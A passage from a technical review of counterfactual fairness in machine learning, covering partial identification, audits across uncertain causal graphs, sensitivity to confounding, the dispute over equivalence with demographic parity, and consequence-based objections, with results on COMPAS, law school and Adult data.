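*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) extends this idea to larger graphs with hidden confounders. It proves that if all recorded variables are categorical, a finite number of latent types can represent both the data and the fairness measure. For four yes-or-no variables linked by hidden confounders, 17 values per latent variable are enough. The paper's algorithm repeatedly samples type frequencies and equations that match the data, calculates the unfairness each time, and reports the middle 95% of the results.

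They applied it to COMPAS risk scores. The table shows how much a different age or sex would change the probability of a high risk score for people with a given criminal record.

| Change | Prior offences | Charge | 95% interval, in points | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 to over 30 | More than 2 | Misdemeanour | 2.9 to 36.7 | 33.8 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | More than 2 | Felony | 1.2 to 25.4 | 24.2 |
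| Female to male | 2 or fewer | Misdemeanour | 7.9 to 47.4 | 39.4 |
| Female to male | 2 or fewer | Felony | −6.3 to 31.0 | 37.2 |
| Female to male | More than 2 | Misdemeanour | −35.6 to 6.6 | 42.1 |
| Female to male | More than 2 | Felony | −40.8 to −2.0 | 38.8 |

Four of the six intervals exclude zero, but none gives a precise estimate. The sampling did not converge for younger defendants with two or fewer prior offences.

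The intervals may also be too narrow, because the sampling starts from assumed probabilities for the types and equations. If the data don't determine an answer, those assumptions influence which values fall in the middle 95%. The full range of samples would be closer to a worst-case bound, as Rho and colleagues suggest.

For race, the counterfactual effect was exactly zero, with no interval, because the graph has no directed path from race to the score. An algorithm inferred the graph from the data, with some restrictions from the researchers. African-American defendants were 25.4 points more likely than others to get a high score, and under the graph the whole difference comes from hidden common causes. Rho and colleagues consider that difference unfair too. However, their introductory example has an arrow from race to criminal record, because a judge may be stricter with some defendants.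 Adding that arrow to the COMPAS graph could make the counterfactual effect of race nonzero.

### Audits across many plausible graphs

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) repeat an audit with many causal graphs. They resample the training data, usually 100 times, and run an algorithm that infers causal graphs from each sample. The auditor can forbid certain arrows or require some variables to come before others. For each graph, they fit linear equations, generate counterfactual records, and count how many of the classifier's predictions change.

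In a simulation with two features, the conclusion depended on what the auditor assumed. These are the shares of negative predictions that a logistic regression made positive when A changed from 0 to 1:

| Assumption | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| A comes before both features | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| No arrow from A to the first feature | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |
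| No arrow from A to the second feature | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |

The third assumption gives the narrowest interval and is probably wrong. The simulation set A by a coin flip, so neither feature could have caused it, and the arrow that the assumption forbids seems to be real. A narrow interval means that the graphs give similar results, which may be because they all contain the same error.

Valério and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, without using race as an input. They assumed that race, age and sex come before criminal history and do not cause one another.

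| Classifier | Low risk to high risk, if white defendants were Black | High risk to low risk, if Black defendants were white |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7% to 42.3%) | 37.2% (36.7% to 37.3%) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8% to 28.8%) | 28.2% (28.2% to 28.2%) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5% to 29.1%) | 39.1% (37.4% to 41.7%) |

Rho and colleagues found no counterfactual effect of race in data from the same source. The two studies audited different predictors, but the difference between their causal graphs is enough to explain the disagreement. Only Valério and colleagues' graph allows race to affect a person's criminal record.

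On the Adult data, an audit without assumptions found no clear discrimination, and its results were very uncertain for men whose high-income prediction might change if they were women. When the auditors required sex, race, age and native country to come first in the causal order, the audit found unfairness against women, with little uncertainty. This experiment used only ten resamples.

The method assumes no hidden variables, and its linear equations preserve ranks. Models 1 and 2 have the same graph, A → X, so an audit that varied only the graph would not reveal that their counterfactuals differ. With linear equations, the audit would give the person with A = 0 and X = 1 a counterfactual of 3, not 1.

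### Fairness under several models at once

A designer can try to satisfy all the plausible models instead of choosing one. Russell, Kusner and colleagues warn in *When Worlds Collide* (2017) that each new model adds constraints, until the only predictor left may be one that gives everyone the same output. Models 1 and 2 alone can make a predictor useless. To be fair under both, it can use only the distance between X and the group average, not whether X is above or below it. If the outcome is Y = X − 2A, that distance does not help, and the best fair prediction is 0 for everyone.

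Russell and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. A prediction may change by up to ε when A changes, and by more than ε with probability δ. For each model, training penalises only the part of a change that exceeds ε. In their experiments, they also required the condition to hold for only 95% of people.

Under model 2, a prediction from w(X − 2A) for the same outcome changes by 2w times the person's distance from the group average. If predictions may change by at most 1 for 95% of people, w can be at most 0.255. At w = 0.255, the root mean squared error is 0.745, compared with 1 for a constant predictor and 0 for X − 2A.

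They reject the simpler idea of averaging predictors that are each fair under one model, and the original example supports them. A predictor that outputs the U inferred under a model is fair under that model. For group 0, both predictors output X, so the average is X. For group 1, one outputs X − 2 and the other outputs 2 − X, so the average is always 0. The person with A = 0 and X = 1 gets a prediction of 1, which becomes 0 under either model if A is switched to 1, so the averaged predictor is unfair under both.

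On the law school data, "When Worlds Collide" combines the Level 2 and Level 3 models, with race as A. As expected, error rose as ε tightened. On COMPAS, the paper uses two graphs that differ in whether other features directly affect the COMPAS score. The classifiers clearly beat a constant prediction even at the strictest δ, and approached the accuracy of an unconstrained classifier as ε grew. A linear classifier matched a neural network once ε reached about 0.13 with δ at 0.5, but that δ allows the limit to fail half the time. The paper reports these results in charts without exact figures. The designer sets ε as a limit, so it should not be read as an estimated interval.

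The final predictor does not need the latents, so a lender could use it like any other. But a reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, objected in a published review that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models. If the list contains only models that preserve ranks, the method does not ensure that the predictor is fair under model 2.

In *Fairness in Machine Learning with Causal Reasoning*, Ball (2018) combined the approach with a variational autoencoder and an adversary to learn one small set of latents that would be fair under several causal graphs. Ball tested the method on simulated data with two wrong graphs, one with extra arrows and one with missing arrows.

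### Sensitivity to hidden confounding

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) test how hidden common causes of the features affect counterfactual fairness. Their law school model has arrows from race to GPA and LSAT and from GPA to LSAT, with independent errors. They train a predictor on the residuals, as in Level 3, and then suppose the errors in GPA and LSAT actually have correlation p. They refit the model with that correlation, generate counterfactuals from it, and measure the average squared change in the predictions. An expert can then judge whether the p needed to cause unacceptable unfairness is plausible.

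The measured unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misfit caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the second. They saw a similar pattern in a survey of British health service staff, where they predicted health from three measures of satisfaction, with race as A. They plot the worst case at each level of confounding but give no intervals or exact figures.

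A simple example suggests that this kind of confounding may do no harm by itself. Let GPA = A + e₁ and LSAT = A + GPA + e₂, where both errors have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Regressing LSAT on A and GPA then gives coefficients of 0.5 and 1.5, while the true coefficients are both 1. A person with A = 0, GPA = 1 and LSAT = 2 has an LSAT residual of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If A were 1, the person's true GPA would be 2 and true LSAT 4, so the residual would still be 4 − 0.5 − 3 = 0.5. The GPA residual is also the same in both cases, so a predictor based on the residuals is still fair.

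The errors in the two coefficients cancel, and they cancel for any correlation if the regression is flexible enough. The unfairness in the experiments therefore probably came from the fitting procedure, such as the penalty on large coefficients. Confounding between features matters more for path-specific fairness, because the regression in this example estimates the direct effect of A on LSAT as 0.5 when it is 1.

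Kilbertus and colleagues also report that the fair predictor was less unfair than ordinary predictors at every level of confounding. But they measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, without switching A. By that measure, a predictor that gave everyone the same number would count as unfair.

Confounding of A itself is a bigger problem. Suppose a hidden common cause of A and X accounts for a share s of the two-point gap between the groups, and A causes the rest. Switching A then changes X by 2(1 − s), but the predictor still subtracts 2, so everyone's prediction changes by 2s. If half of the gap comes from confounding, the person with A = 0 and X = 1 has a counterfactual X of 2, and the prediction falls from 1 to 0. The group averages don't determine s, so a modeller who doesn't know it can say only that the change is between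 0 and 2 points, assuming that s is between 0 and 1.

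## The dispute over whether counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity

An auditor can check demographic parity from recorded predictions and group labels, but testing counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, which the data may not determine. If the two criteria were equivalent, the auditor could skip the causal model, and most of the problems with latent variables and generators would no longer matter.

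### Two theorems

Rosenblatt and Witter claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are nearly the same. They assume that U is independent of A. Kusner and colleagues define U so that no recorded variable causes it, and Rosenblatt and Witter add that nothing causes A in any causal model they know of.

Their proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity has three steps:

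1. For each record in group a, the predictions Ŷ_a(U) and Ŷ_a′(U) have the same distribution, by the definition of counterfactual fairness.
2. Averaging over all the records in group a gives, on one side, the group's real predictions and, on the other, the predictions the same people would get in group a′.
3. Since U has the same distribution in both groups, the second of these is also the distribution of real predictions in group a′.

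This assumes that the prediction depends on the true U. A school has only an estimate of U, which can depend on A even when the causal model is correct.

The proof of the converse starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and uses its output as the estimate of U. A new predictor then returns that estimate. Parity makes the estimate independent of A, and switching A leaves it unchanged, so the new predictor counts as counterfactually fair.

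The theorem's argument can also label decisions counterfactually fair when they are not. Suppose a lender approves the better-qualified half of group 1 and the worse-qualified half of group 0. The approval rates are equal, so under the theorem the lender can define U as "approved" and call the decisions counterfactually fair. But if qualification is the real background factor and A does not affect it, switching A would reverse every decision.

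### Simple corrections against causal methods

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six predictors on the law school data, with four groups defined by race and sex. Two were simple corrections to an ordinary regression. The first rescales each group's predictions to match the mean and spread of the whole population. The second takes a student's rank within the group and assigns the prediction at that rank in the whole population. The Kruskal–Wallis statistic in the table grows as the groups' average ranks move apart.

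| Predictor | RMSE | Kruskal–Wallis statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.881 | 829 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.933 | 221 |
| Level 2 (inferred knowledge) | 0.936 | 0.346 |
| Level 3 (residuals) | 0.908 | 69.3 |
| Rescaling within groups | 0.919 | 0.165 |
| Matching ranks | 0.921 | 0.035 |

The corrections were more accurate than Level 2 and came just as close to parity. Level 3 was the most accurate but clearly violated parity, and its residuals were not independent of race and sex, which is evidence against the Level 3 equations. Silva objects that calling such a predictor counterfactually fair is meaningless if its causal model is wrong.

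The table has other problems. Level 3 has a lower error than the predictor that omits race and sex, whereas Kusner and colleagues found the reverse, so the implementations probably differ. The paper also treats the test's p-value of 0.951 for Level 2 as the probability that parity holds. The p-value shows only that the test found no difference in typical ranks, and groups with different spreads could still pass.

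Rosenblatt and Witter also propose that a fair predictor should keep an unfair predictor's ranking of people within each group. This is desirable only if the original ranking was right. Their two corrections preserve the ranking by construction, while the causal methods reordered a sample of 40 Black men. Silva expected the reordering because the methods use different information to predict a noisy outcome.

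### The step that Silva rejects

Silva accepts the first theorem for the narrow case in which nothing confounds A and the predictor uses only U. A predictor that uses other non-descendants of A can be counterfactually fair without satisfying parity. In the earlier example of women born ten years later than men on average, a prediction based on birth year would differ between the groups even though gender does not affect when anyone is born. Path-specific fairness has no simple link to parity because it permits some effects of A.

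Silva rejects the converse because giving the predictor's output the name U does not make it a cause of anything. The counterexample uses two values for each person: X₀, the feature they would have in group 0, and X₁, the one they would have in group 1. Both are normal, and their correlation is ρ. The predictor standardises X within each group:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}.$$

Predictions are standard normal in both groups, so parity holds. But if someone in group 0 gets the prediction z, their prediction in group 1 would be normal with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². The two agree only if ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.5, a person with a prediction of 1 would get 0.5 on average in the other group, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Nobody's record contains both X₀ and X₁, so neither observation nor an experiment reveals ρ. (The two models compared in the previous section have ρ = 1 and ρ = −1.)

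Demographic parity can imply counterfactual fairness under stronger assumptions. If X = A + e, and each person keeps the same e when A changes, any linear predictor that is independent of A must be a function of X − A, which is e. Silva argues that this result depends on the causal assumption. It also requires the predictor to be linear. A nonlinear predictor that gives e in group 0 and −e in group 1 satisfies parity when e is symmetric around 0, but switching A reverses the sign of every prediction.

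### Choosing the model after seeing the predictor

A weaker version of the converse is true. For any predictor that satisfies parity, a modeller can construct a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually fair. In this model, U consists of the prediction and some independent noise, and X is drawn from the real records in the relevant group that received that prediction. Parity makes U independent of A, so the model reproduces the data. Switching A changes X but not the prediction.

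However, as Silva notes, an adversary can pick a different model that also explains the data and makes the same predictor unfair, unless the predictor is constant. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* had already shown that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given. In their setting, only the predictor is given, and they can build "a causal model of our choice".

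The disagreement is therefore about what a causal model is for. Silva treats it as a claim about how the world produced the data, and that claim has to be defended on other grounds. Kusner and colleagues define the criterion the same way, and under that definition the second theorem fails. The theorem is still a useful warning, because a company allowed to choose its causal model afterwards can certify any predictor that satisfies parity, including the lender's.

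### Causal structures that match group criteria

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) find that the group criterion corresponding to counterfactual fairness depends on the causal graph, specifically on how A and Y came to be correlated in the data.

- **Measurement error:** A affects whether the outcome is recorded correctly, as when biased policing affects which crimes lead to prosecution. Counterfactual fairness then matches demographic parity.
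- **Selection on the outcome:** A and Y both affect who enters the dataset, as when sick people and richer people are more likely to have laboratory tests. The match is equalized odds.
- **Selection on the features:** A and X both affect who enters, as when a bank has data only on people who chose to become customers. The match is *calibration*, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same outcome rate in every group.

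An invented example shows why selection changes the criterion. Each group has 100 sick and 100 healthy people, and a test that A does not affect is positive for 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Everyone enters the dataset except half of the healthy people in group 0. In the dataset, the test is positive for 50% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, so it violates demographic parity, but its error rates are still the same in both groups, as equalized odds requires. Selection has made health and A dependent in the data, which violates Rosenblatt and Witter's starting assumption.

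Anthis and Veitch checked the matches on the Adult data with a simulated A and three artificial biases. The table shows the differences between groups for their counterfactually fair predictor.

| Bias in the data | Parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

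In each row, only the predicted criterion is close to zero.

The theorems require that nothing confounds A. They also require the association between A and Y to be "purely spurious", meaning that, once A is known, only features that A does not affect carry information about Y. The second condition excludes the policing example, in which race affects neighbourhood and neighbourhood affects arrests.

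A third condition is *faithfulness*, which means that no causal effects happen to cancel out. Silva's standardised predictor violates it by cancelling the effect of A to reach parity. The earlier two-cell sorting of drivers also violates it, since it used only X and satisfied parity but treated a driver differently when A changed. Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing tools for group fairness to enforce counterfactual fairness, but a penalty on group differences rewards this kind of cancellation. If the graph is right, failing the matching group test is good evidence of counterfactual unfairness, but passing it is much weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness, especially if the predictor was trained to pass.

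### Parity among people with the same latent value

Generali Lince and colleagues proved in 2026 that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity *within each level of U*. Among people with the same U, predictions must have the same distribution in every group.

The proof constructs a person's counterfactual features by inferring u from their record, setting A to a′ and redrawing the noise. The real features of people in group a′ with the same u are generated in the same way, so the person's counterfactual predictions have the same distribution as those people's real predictions.

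This argument requires that U is independent of A, that a known function recovers U exactly from X and A, and that the counterfactual world has fresh noise. Averaging over U then gives overall parity, which does not imply parity within levels.

Their simulation shows the difference. U lies between 0 and 1, and it raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other:

$$Y \approx U + e \ \text{ in group 1}, \qquad Y \approx -U + e \ \text{ in group 0}.$$

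The noise e is a recorded feature with mean 0. The most accurate way to reach overall parity is to subtract 0.5 from predictions in group 1 and add 0.5 in group 0. The average prediction for people with U = 1 is then 0.5 in group 1 and −0.5 in group 0. Under parity within each level of U, the prediction is e for everyone. In the experiment, an existing method for overall parity had an RMSE of 0.495 and removed only three quarters of the counterfactual unfairness. The new method removed almost all of it, with an RMSE of 0.585. Predicting from U alone was equally fair but less accurate, with an RMSE of 0.642, because it ignored e.

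This also depends on the assumption of fresh noise. A predictor that outputs e in group 1 and −e in group 0 satisfies parity at every level of U, but it would be counterfactually unfair if people kept the same noise when their group changed.

The researchers also inferred U with a VAE on the law school data and compared Black and white students. The figures are relative to a predictor with no fairness constraint.

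| Source of U | Predictor | RMSE | Overall gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | U only | 1.003 | 0.687 |
| Standard VAE | Parity within levels of U | 1.003 | 0.716 |
| VAE with an MMD penalty | U only | 1.038 | 0.009 |
| VAE with an MMD penalty | Parity within levels of U | 1.027 | 0.010 |

The standard VAE's latent contained information about race, so equalising predictions among students with the same latent left about 70% of the gap. Adding the MMD penalty removed nearly all of the gap. As in earlier experiments, this does not show that the latent measures ability. The theorem applies only if the modeller has the right U.

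### When fair admissions become a lottery

A predictor that satisfies counterfactual fairness under the right causal model may still lead to bad decisions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) argues that designers should judge policies by their consequences, because formal fairness criteria can harm the groups they are supposed to protect.

Their main example is a college that sees each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and scores. If changing an applicant's race could, with some probability, move them from any score to any other, the only counterfactually fair policy is to admit everyone with the same probability.

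To see why, let p be the highest admission probability of any applicant. Fairness requires the admission probabilities for that applicant's possible counterfactual records to average p. None is above p, so they must all equal p. These records cover every score in the other group, so everyone in that group has probability p. The remaining applicants' counterfactual records are all in that group, so these applicants must have probability p too. This argument uses the more demanding test from the law school discussion, which runs the policy on the counterfactual record, and reaches the same conclusion as the noisy one-feature example there.

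Adding age, which race does not affect, would let the college admit people by age but still not by score. However, if race shifts everyone's score by the same constant, the college can admit people by score, using a separate cut-off for each group, with cut-offs that differ by that constant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare.

In another simulation, a million applicants competed for 250,000 places. The admissions committee wanted to admit students who were likely to graduate and more students from a disadvantaged group, but its members disagreed about how to balance the two aims. A lottery would be a poor choice for every member. The college could instead admit as many students from each group as a lottery would, but choose the best-prepared, then give a few more places to the disadvantaged group. The class would be both better prepared and more diverse than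 one chosen by lottery.

A more general theorem covers path-specific fairness. Under some technical conditions, for almost every distribution of applicants and any policy that satisfies the criterion, there is an alternative that every committee member would prefer. This is because an efficient policy sets one cut-off per group, and a few cut-offs cannot satisfy all the constraints that path-specific fairness imposes. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it imposes only one constraint in this setting, so the two criteria also differ in their practical consequences.

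"Worse for everyone" refers to the committee, since an applicant with a very low score does better in a lottery. A medical example avoids this conflict of interests. Asian patients are more likely to have diabetes than white patients of the same age and body mass index. If doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk exceeds 1.5% and the estimate ignores race, they screen white patients whose actual risk is above 1%, but Asian patients only if theirs is above 3%. Some patients in both groups get a decision they would not want if they had a better estimate. This example shows a drawback of ignoring race, but the paper predicts greater losses from criteria that also remove its indirect effects.

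### Replies to the case from consequences

Silva answers complaints of this kind by separating predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness restricts what information a prediction may use. A college can then combine the prediction with other aims, such as a minimum intake from a given background. Silva concedes that the 2017 abstract used "prediction" and "decision" interchangeably.

This reply deals with the diversity problem better than with the lottery. The proof about the highest probability p also applies to a predicted grade, so under the same assumptions a fair prediction based on race and score would also have to be constant. The modeller can avoid this only by assuming that race has more regular effects, or by using the weaker test, which holds the inferred U fixed.

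Another reply is that accuracy on biased data may be the wrong goal. Anthis and Veitch prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor on a dataset distorted by selection can be the most accurate predictor in the undistorted population. For selection on the outcome, this also requires the outcome to be equally common in the dataset and the population. In their experiment with this kind of selection, the fair predictor was 86.6% accurate on the undistorted data, as accurate as a predictor trained on that data. With measurement error, which the theorem does not cover, the fair predictor was 82.0% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the one trained on undistorted data. This reply does not apply to the simulated college, where race does affect preparation and graduation.

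Silva also discusses an objection by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who worry that counterfactual fairness would treat an applicant whose disability halves their available study time as merely average. Silva replies with a predictor that combines the scores an applicant would get with and without the disability. Suppose two applicants both score 150, only the first has the disability, and it would lower either applicant's score by 8 points. With and without the disability, the first would score 150 and 158, and the second 142 and 150. Any positively weighted sum of these scores ranks the first applicant higher.

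Silva also raises the harder question of whether a higher ranking helps someone who will face the same obstacles after admission, since a student who fails has lost time and money. Silva argues that institutions should bear more of that risk, for example by funding loans or making it easy to transfer between programmes. This treats the issue as one of public policy rather than prediction, which is close to what Corbett-Davies and colleagues wanted.

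### Can anyone switch race or sex?

All of these arguments depend on "the same person with a different race" being a meaningful idea. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite the statisticians' maxim "no causation without manipulation". They suggest studying perceived race instead, as in the experiments with names on job applications, which test only how an employer reacts.

*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, describes a broader objection by Lily Hu. Judea Pearl wrote that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. Hu considers this question incoherent because race is a social position that shapes the rest of a person's life, not a trait that can change alone.

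Counterfactual fairness avoids that version of the problem by letting the descendants of race change as well. Hu argues that this leaves too many possible counterfactuals. Jamal is a Black student with a GPA of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, could be

- a student at the same school with a GPA of 3.7,
- a student at the same school with 3.9, after adjusting for the racial gap there, or
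- a student at a mostly white school nearby with 3.82, after adjusting for the national gap.

A predictor that adds 0.2 to Black students' GPAs treats Jamal the same as the second Greg but not the other two. Anthis and Veitch raise a similar question about what else would change for a Black defendant if he were white. He might have been born to white parents, or his parents might have been born to white parents, and the family might or might not have lived in the same neighbourhood. They leave the question unresolved.

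Silva argues that race may still be a cause even though it has many components and no single intervention controls them all. Some of those components can have effects, and Silva points to obesity research as a model for discussing the causal effects of such composite variables. This is a good answer to the claim that race is never a cause, but it does not determine which of the three Gregs to use, so the modeller still has to specify which components change.

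If nobody makes that choice explicitly, the VAE's training data determines it. A VAE that learns the effect of race from records at Jamal's school will tend to generate the Greg with 3.9. National records would produce a smaller adjustment, and a predictor trained to be fair under one set of records could fail an audit based on the other.
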